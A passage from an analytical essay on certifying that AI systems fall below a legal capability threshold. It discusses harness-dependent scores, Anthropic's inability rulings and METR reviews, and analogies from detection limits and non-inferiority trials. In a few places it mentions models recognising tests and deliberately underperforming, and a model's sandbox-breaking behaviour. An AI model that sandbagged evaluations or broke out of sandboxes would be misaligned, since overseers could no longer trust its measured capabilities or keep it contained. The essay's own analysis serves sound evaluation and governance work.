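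In practice the cases wouldn't be independent, because one new technique can raise the scores of every model then in use. The 59 forecasts might all hold or all fail if they were made in the same year. A forecast can also hold because nobody tried hard to beat it. When ARC Evals published the guidelines, it had not yet done a full evaluation by this method.

Until such a record exists, the best evidence comes from cases in which the model stayed the same and the conditions changed.

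### One model on two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched in September 2026. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories (compaction).

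The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons ("max" and "high"). At matched settings the results are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

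At every setting, the Standard harness understated what Astra could score by at least 36 points. If a law had set the threshold for superhuman performance at 80% on this test, a tester using only the Standard harness would have judged the model to be below it all six times.

Spending more would not have revealed the mistake. The standard runs already cost more ($26,000 to $50,000 each) than the adapter runs ($17,000 to $23,000 each). Scores on the Standard harness also seemed to be levelling off, as the last two increases in effort added 4.5 points and then 3.4. If each further increase had added three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would have approached about 73%. A forecaster with only these results could reasonably have put the ceiling there, about 26 points too low.

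OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after its release. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The model and the games were the same in both cases, though the figures are OpenAI's own. (Sol's better-known score of 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so pairing it with 38.3% overstates the gain.)

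OpenAI looked for the fault because it found the low score puzzling. A developer who wanted its model certified as below superhuman level would have had no reason to look, and an outside tester might not know how the developer had trained the model to manage its memory.

Other developers' models can gain too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. The two results are not directly comparable, because the percentage score also depends on how many actions the model takes, so a model that clears every level inefficiently can still score below 100%.

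In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, but rejects as unfair any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but a certifier has a different purpose. A higher score from even an unfair harness shows that the earlier score was not an upper limit on this test, although some of the skill may come from the person who wrote the harness.

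### Systems built around existing models

Independent developers have also obtained large gains from models they didn't train. A company called Poetiq built a system that checks and refines the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that the system scored 54%, at $30 per task, on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the grid-puzzle test. The model alone scored 31%, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Both scores come from the same model, so the difference is a reasonable measure of what extra software and computing can add.

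Johan Land, an independent researcher, reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 soon afterwards. His system generates up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, working from text, images and computer code, then asks three copies of a model to compare all the reasoning and choose two answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9%. The 20-point difference doesn't measure GPT-5.2's elicitation gap, because only 21 of the 29 candidates come from that model, while seven come from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The system also cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 alone.

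Google's AI co-mathematician also shows a large gain, though the comparison is imperfect. It divides a research problem among several agents that write code, search the literature and review one another's arguments. In a blind test by Epoch AI, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) from FrontierMath Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) notes that Epoch's usual harness limits the number of tokens, while Google's system had no token limit, used its own tools and could spend up to 48 hours on each problem. One of its agents can also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger system than the base model. The test used the uncorrected version of Tier 4, so faulty problems may have lowered both scores.

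The co-mathematician got the better score, 48%, but failed on two problems that at least one earlier system had solved. A certifier who took 48% as the limit for AI on this test would therefore already have been wrong when the result came out.

### Where the gains come from

Small changes in a prompt can affect a model's score for reasons that are hard to guess. Land compared nine ways of writing the puzzle grids as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. When he gave the models pictures, slightly distorted ones worked better than exact copies. He suspects that the models processed the exact pictures as tables of numbers rather than as shapes. A tester could easily have tried only exact pictures and missed this improvement. This supports the premise that nobody can tell when elicitation is complete.

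Tools can change how a model approaches a problem. On one of Google's internal test questions, about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle and gave it to an existing solver program. Without the extra software, Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder.

Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to identify the right answer. Land's system generated at least one correct candidate answer for 86% of 167 public ARC-AGI-2 test items, but its final answers were correct for only 77%. On 17 items, it produced a correct answer but discarded it. Better selection could therefore have raised the score by about ten points with the same underlying models.

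*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at AISI, measured the effect of letting models work for longer. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. In the main experiment, each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Models could summarise their earlier work and submit up to 999 answers. In one condition they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement.

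Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can miss more of a model's ability with each generation. (The Erdős conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 is a small example of the same effect.)

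Forecasters can't safely assume that the next model's elicitation gap will resemble the last one's. A flat curve isn't reliable evidence of a limit either, since a cap on steps or time can flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because they used simple methods and didn't tune the harness to each benchmark.

Further training can also raise scores a great deal, and it contributed to the large gain Ginsburg reported on the informatics problems. It changes the model itself, so it matters for a certificate only if the law covers modified versions, as the American bill does.

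Models built after a test can also raise the tested model's score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these harnesses, it outscored a much larger model without a harness on all four. The gains were largest where the stronger model could turn its reasoning into fixed steps of a program. The small model's developer couldn't have tested a harness that didn't exist yet. A law that covers any system someone can "easily" modify would presumably count the model and harness together, even if one attributes the skill to the program.

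### When a new harness makes little difference

These cases may exaggerate the usual effect, because large gains attract attention. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance. On the larger of their two task sets, eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses ruled out a difference of more than five points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many.

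They found exceptions in both directions. One harness, OpenCode, scored eight to nine points below the other two with a Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit a length limit, but 14 points above one of them with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain from newer releases when the model stayed the same.

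Two broader comparisons found that the harness usually matters less than the model. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effect of each harness was less than one point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a range of about 45 points between models and nine between harnesses across many benchmarks. A nine-point difference is still enough to change the verdict on a system that scores five points below the best humans.

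*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some larger gaps. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Liu and Han caution that most such figures come from single runs, and that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to six points. Noise alone could easily produce a three-point gap, but probably not the 9.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores.

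These findings are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 results. The official harness there discarded information that the models needed, whereas the three coding harnesses are mature products in daily use. Once a harness has no serious fault, replacing it with another good one seems to raise scores little on familiar work.

Testers therefore need a way to find serious faults. The ARC Evals guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which have an easy general fix, from "real" ones, which don't. A tester should correct every spurious failure or count the attempt as a success, and should make an honest effort to fix the real ones on a separate set of practice tasks. One example the guidelines give of a real failure is a model struggling to compress the information from a long task to fit in its memory. In 2026, however, turning on a compression setting helped triple a score on ARC-AGI-3. A tester can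 therefore follow the guidelines carefully and still classify a temporary problem as a real failure.

On this evidence, forecasting how far a model's score will rise looks workable for established kinds of work, such as repairing software, if the tester tries several mature harnesses and large budgets. Forecasts look much less reliable for new kinds of test, where the first results may be tens of points too low. For a system near the superhuman level, the argument that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on capability is very hard to rebut.

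### What controlled conditions could bound

A regulator could try to limit $g$ by controlling the conditions instead of predicting every improvement. The simplest control is a fixed test protocol, which specifies the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. The results are useful for comparing models and checking a developer's figures, but any limit they give holds only under that protocol, as Astra's two scores show. If the law defined capability by the protocol, a developer could build a system that does badly under the test conditions but well under the conditions in which customers use it.

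A tester who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, can remove some causes of failure, such as refusals, poor use of tools and unfamiliarity with the format. Models can also recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them, so failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might reveal a hidden ability when people can supply examples of correct work, but they doubt that it would work for superhuman abilities, because nobody has such examples. Their objection is weaker where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, because a model can then learn by trial and error. For most other kinds of work, testers learn least from fine-tuning when a model's ability is close to superhuman.

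If only the tester can fine-tune the model, the tester's failure to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that ordinary users couldn't elicit it either, because the tester can retrain the model, remove its safety training and spend heavily, while a customer can only type prompts. This holds only as long as nobody steals the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites expert opinion that determined states could already steal the most advanced models.

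A developer could go further and lock the deployment conditions, by keeping the model on its own servers and offering it only with the tested harness and budget, with no fine-tuning. The certificate would then have to cover only what users could do through that product, so a smaller allowance for $g$ might be justified. The lock would have to be quite restrictive. According to TNW, the features that raised Astra's score are documented and any developer can call them, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw them from customers before the lower score could reflect what they could do with the model.

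Even then, customers could write their own software to summarise a game's history, open several accounts to get more attempts, or combine the model's answers with those of other models. ARC Evals warns that clever prompting and tooling are hard to bound even when nobody outside the developer has the model. Limits on the public product also don't restrict the developer's own staff, who could use the same model with better tools and a much larger budget unless the certificate applied to them too.

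Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, removes all of these restrictions. Anyone who downloads them can choose the harness and the budget, fine-tune the model, and run as many copies as their computers allow. Attackers then have essentially the same access as evaluators, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a large improvement a year later. A certificate for an open-weight model would therefore have to allow for every later improvement anyone might make, including harnesses written by stronger models.

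## How developers have tried to rule capabilities out

Some AI companies already make findings much like those a certificate would contain. Before releasing a model, they decide whether it has reached a level at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy and gives its reasons in a *system card*, a long report that accompanies each model.

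None of these company thresholds is set at superhuman level. One of them was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, which is far below the level of the best researchers. A sound finding that a model can't do that job would show that it falls outside a law covering only systems that match the best humans on *all* tasks, but wouldn't be enough to show that it falls outside a broader law. Once a model can do the job, the same tests don't measure how far it is below the best humans.

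### Safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It had not shown this either, so it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 was below the next level, ASL-4, for autonomy, and METR later saw the internal evidence for that conclusion.

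OpenAI has also classified models as "High" risk as a precaution. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and in September it classified the model as Critical. That doubt was an early warning, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts will be.

A developer loses fairly little by taking this kind of precaution, because it can still sell the model. Under a prohibition, the same doubt would make the model illegal, so the developer would have much more reason to dismiss that doubt.

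### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling this out, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them.

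In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up takes an expert about eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40. The model reached 190-fold with the standard harness, equivalent to slightly less than eight hours of expert work, and 427-fold with an experimental harness, equivalent to more than 40. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

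Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, below the pass mark of 22.5, or half. The result had no consequences, because the mark belonged to an earlier checkpoint whose requirements Anthropic had already met. If just three of the 45 problems (7%) had tests that reject correct solutions, the model solved more than half of the sound ones. OpenAI's audit found such tests in at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

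The ruling therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

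METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the final count should have been 15 negative answers and one missing. Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied more risk, which could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. The survey form also described a table of questions as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

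I think the survey's worst fault is that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same. A larger sample would not have fixed this, though 16 is also very few. Even if none of the 16 disagreed with the ruling, up to 17% of all technical staff might have (at 95% confidence). Anthropic also had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would be too many.

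Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was weak. It described the model as in a "gray zone", said it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold, and prepared the kind of risk report that its policy requires for a model above the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a scientific field. Evidence from public use is helpful, but a regulator can't get it before release unless the law allows a trial period.

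### Novel weapons

Anthropic's tests of biological weapons capabilities also gave conflicting results for Opus 4.6. The model exceeded the lower rule-out threshold on all six computational biology tasks for the first time. It scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions, while PhD biologists had scored 14% on some of the same questions. Anthropic did not base a ruling on the creative biology test because it considered the results too hard to interpret.

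The ruling relied more on expert red-teaming and on a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with the model's help. The mark for ruling out the capability was an average of 1.8 critical failures per protocol, and protocols with more failures than that counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which is a comfortable margin. But the number of failures in Anthropic's three trials follows the time that people had:

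| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The differences may come from the extra days rather than the models. Someone trying to make a weapon could take months, and these trials don't show how many failures would remain by then.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August the company had updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research. The novel-weapons threshold is now called CB-2. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached it, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model gives two reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold, and it kept several of the weaknesses that had led to that judgment. These weaknesses limit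 its ability to replace scarce human expertise.

Anthropic made the same ruling in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model to work on research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Scores on this test still have plenty of room to rise, and a persistent weakness on it is much better evidence than a survey of colleagues. thezvi agrees with the ruling, but asks what score would have changed it. Unless that score was stated in advance, a regulator couldn't tell how close the model had come to it.

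Anthropic has also compared other new models with earlier ones. In May it ruled that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't go beyond the company's most capable model (*System Card* for Opus 4.8, 2026), and in July that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 (*System Card* for Opus 5, 2026). This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in the ruling on the older model carries over to the newer one. Small gains can also add up across comparisons. If each one can miss an improvement of two points, five in a row can miss ten.

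### A doubling of the pace of research

Anthropic's newer threshold for AI research includes a measure of what the whole company achieves. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. In September, for Opus 5.5, it said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

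METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast successive models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3.

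According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

METR also reviewed the August ruling. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, 16 weeks after 15 July, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

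A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model did not double the pace of research. According to thezvi, the company estimated that the model sped up research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. thezvi concludes that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling.

That is right about the total acceleration, since a certificate at 95% confidence would allow at most about five such refits in 100. But the threshold concerns acceleration due to AI. If METR's 80% applies here, AI accounts for an acceleration of about 1.7 times, with an upper limit of about 2.0. The model would then probably be below the threshold, though the upper limit is roughly equal to it.

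The day after the release, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing quoted by thezvi that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic now expected this from future models. It also warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until it had happened.

A developer's best model may be stronger than the one it releases. Infobae reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one, so a certificate for the released version would not have covered the stronger one inside the company. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay below the threshold, but offers no direct evidence.

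### Independence and error

The evidence in these cases is of four kinds, and all of it depends on the developer to some extent.

| Kind of evidence | Who produced it | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Mostly the developer | Saturation, weak harnesses, faulty tasks |
| Staff opinion | The developer's employees | Wording, shared assumptions, an interest in the result |
| Observed work output | The developer's records | Delay, choice of the earlier period for comparison |
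| Outside review | METR and others | Limited access, reliance on the developer's data |

Test scores are the easiest evidence for someone else to check, if the developer shares the tasks. But Anthropic's engineers used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the system that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be small for Opus 4.6, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand. Suspicion of being tested was also more frequent in Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

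Estimates from staff and outside experts can be too high or too low. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Outside experts had guessed too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

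The elicitation gap should be smaller for observed output than for tests, because a company that uses a model for its own research has every reason to get the best out of it. But output becomes visible only after people have used the model for some time, and it also depends on hiring, computing power and new ideas. It would be a poor measure of whether a system can match the best chemist or lawyer, because few companies employ enough top chemists or lawyers to notice the difference.

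Outside reviewers don't sell the models they assess, but they often have to work from what the developer gives them. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access and the right to disclose any redactions. It reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although a regulator with legal powers could demand to see the data.

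In June, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It also relied on the long-term trend, which is good evidence against a sudden jump only while the trend lasts. Five months later, METR reported that Anthropic's trend had become about twice as steep.

Using several kinds of evidence should make a ruling safer, but only if any one of them can block it. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model passed most of the automated tests and Anthropic turned to the survey instead. Suppose two methods each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, and their errors are independent. The chance of a false clearance is 0.25% if both methods must clear the model, but almost 10% if the developer can use whichever one does.

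### Forecasts that inability arguments would fail

An *inability argument* justifies releasing a model on the grounds that it can't do anything sufficiently dangerous. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

He was right about many of the tests. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for automated research and all of its current cybersecurity tests. But companies kept making inability arguments by relying on people's judgement instead of benchmark scores. Anthropic was still making them in November 2026, and METR accepted the conclusion of at least one, the February ruling on Opus 4.6.

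A METR researcher made a narrower forecast in 2026 that, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced systems by mid-2027. Anthropic's tests for automated research could already no longer do this in February. Scores on its biology exercise can still rise, but experts mark it by hand, so it isn't really a counterexample to a forecast about benchmarks. The forecast looks likely to be right, though mid-2027 is still several months away.

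Benchmarks for superhuman ability could stay useful somewhat longer, but would also be harder to build, because the best humans set a higher standard than an entry-level researcher.

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer he expected that, instead of making inability arguments, developers would have to show that a model can't cause harm while they are watching it closely. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards are a step in that direction. A prohibition based on capability doesn't allow this, since a system above the limit is illegal however well its developer guards it.

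A regulator would therefore have to decide the doubtful cases on capability alone. If the law had used Anthropic's thresholds and refused a certificate whenever the margin was unclear, the regulator would have refused one to Opus 4.6, which METR later agreed was not close to automating research. The same rule would probably have stopped the July models, which Anthropic cleared and METR thinks may already have passed the threshold.

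## How other fields certify that something is below a limit

Regulators in other fields often have to establish that something is below a limit. Factories have to show that their waste water doesn't contain too much mercury, and drug companies have to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one. Inspectors check that governments haven't moved plutonium from civilian plants into weapons. All these fields have ways of allowing for measurement error, and an AI regulator could copy some of them.

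### Detection limits in chemistry

A chemist looking for a trace of a radioactive substance counts the particles a sample emits. Background radiation also triggers the detector, so a slightly high count may come from the substance or from chance.

Chemists once used many definitions of the smallest amount they could detect. Lloyd Currie replaced them with a consistent set in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968). He applied eight common definitions to a single measurement and got limits that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST, the US standards institute where he worked, in a later account of the paper under the same title.

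Currie distinguished the *critical level*, the reading at which a chemist declares a substance present, from the *detection limit*, the true amount that the chemist will reliably detect.

A chemist counts particles from the sample and from a *blank*, which is known not to contain the substance, and subtracts the blank's count from the sample's. If the background averages 100 counts, each count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and the difference between two blanks has a standard deviation of about 14. So that at most 5% of blanks test positive, the chemist sets the critical level at 1.645 times that, or about 23 counts.

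A sample with a true signal of exactly 23 counts will fall below the critical level half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the true signal has to be about 49 counts. For a background of $B$ counts, the two levels are

$$L_C = 2.33\sqrt{B}, \qquad L_D = 2.71 + 4.65\sqrt{B}.$$

"Not detected" therefore means the signal is probably below 49 counts, not that the substance is absent. A sample with a true signal of 30 counts would give the same result about a third of the time.

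Counting for longer lowers the limit:

| Counting time | Background counts | Critical level | Detection limit | Detection limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 23 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 74 | 150 | 15 |
| 100 minutes | 10,000 | 233 | 468 | 4.7 |

A developer who reports no evidence of a dangerous capability could also state a detection limit, the lowest level of the skill that the test procedure would detect 95% of the time. Kaur's proposal to measure how often a procedure detects a known skill would give the detection rate at one skill level. But more testing won't lower the limit as steadily as it does in chemistry, because it doesn't reduce the elicitation gap.

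### Guard bands

Even when a chemist can measure a substance well, the amount may be too close to a legal limit for the chemist to be sure which side it is on. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, explains how to decide such cases. One method is to use a *guard band*, a range just inside the limit in which a result doesn't count as a pass. The band is commonly $2u$ wide, where $u$ is the standard uncertainty of the measurement.

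In one of the guide's examples, a type of diode must have a breakdown voltage of −5.40 volts or lower. A laboratory measures −5.47 volts, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts, so the diode has a 92% chance of meeting the requirement. With a guard band of 0.10 volts, however, the reading must be −5.50 volts or lower, so the diode fails.

In another example, a drinks container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. Its measured burst pressure is 509.7, with an uncertainty of 8.6. The guard band raises the pass mark to 507.2. The container therefore passes, and the chance that it met the requirement is 99%.

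Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. A guard band of $2u$ reduces this risk to at most 2.3% for any item that passes, provided the errors follow a normal distribution. More precise measurement makes the guard band narrower. If the laboratory had measured the diode with an uncertainty of only 0.02 volts, the pass mark would have been −5.44 and the diode would have passed.

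Police have to prove that a driver was speeding, so they put the guard band above the limit. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2%, they need a reading of about 107 to be 99.9% sure of the offence, and they don't fine drivers measured between 100 and 107. When developers have to prove that a system is legal, as in Aguirre's scheme, the guard band belongs below the limit.

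OIML restricts these methods to a single quantity with an "essentially unique true value" and assumes that testers have already corrected every significant systematic error they know of. AI evaluations have trouble meeting either condition. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same games, and a guard band based on the variation between repeated runs would not have covered the difference.

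According to the guide, wrong verdicts are also rarer when manufacturers seldom make items near the limit. Without a guard band, an item that exceeds the limit by five standard uncertainties would pass about once in 3.5 million tests, but one that exceeds it by half a standard uncertainty would pass 31% of the time. A prohibition on superhuman systems might well lead developers to build systems just below the limit, since those would be the most capable products they could legally sell.

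### Non-inferiority trials in medicine

When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so a company may have to test its new drug against an established one. Under FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the company must show that any loss of effectiveness compared with the old drug is smaller than a stated margin.

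One example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, had found that it reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA required reteplase to preserve at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so its death rate could be at most 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. A trial ruled out a larger increase with 95% confidence, and the FDA approved the drug.

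The company has to set the margin before the trial, so it can't choose one to fit its results. An AI regulator could easily adopt this rule. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would not have satisfied it, because it had no pass mark beforehand.

A small difference between two drugs can also mean that neither worked in that trial. Since 1985, US regulations have therefore required companies to assess whether such a trial could have detected a difference, a property the FDA calls *assay sensitivity*. Even well-run trials of antidepressants and painkillers often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after heart attacks found no effect, although the other trials all favoured aspirin.

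The FDA warns that a carelessly run trial makes non-inferiority easier to show. If patients skip their pills or doctors measure the results badly, the two treatments look more alike than they are.

A comparison between an AI system and people differs slightly, because the developer wants to show that the system is worse. Faulty tasks that affect both sides shrink the gap between their scores and cause false alarms. A harness that discards the system's memory lowers only the system's score, which widens the gap and can cause a false clearance. A certifier should therefore check the system's test conditions even more carefully than the people's.

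Assay sensitivity carries over well to capability evaluations, because a tester can check for it with the kind of positive control Kaur recommends. If the control model did badly, the tester would discard the system's results too.

The FDA's method for reteplase also assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. Doctors tested ACE inhibitors for heart failure, for example, before beta blockers became part of standard treatment, so nobody can be sure that they still add as much benefit. An allowance for better elicitation has a similar weakness if testers base it on last year's models.

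The FDA's method is cautious because it in effect adds the standard error from the old trials to the standard error from the new trial. This gives a larger total than Miller's method, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. If the human score and the system's score each had a standard error of one point, the gap needed for 95% confidence would be 2.3 points under Miller's method and 3.3 under the FDA's. An AI regulator could use the same precaution to allow for imperfect human baselines.

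### Safety factors in toxicology

Toxicologists seldom have good experiments on people, so they usually start with the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals and divide it by safety factors. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed a factor of 100 for food additives in 1954. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

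If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, toxicologists divide by 100 and set the limit for people at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If even the lowest dose tested harms the rats, toxicologists might divide by another ten.

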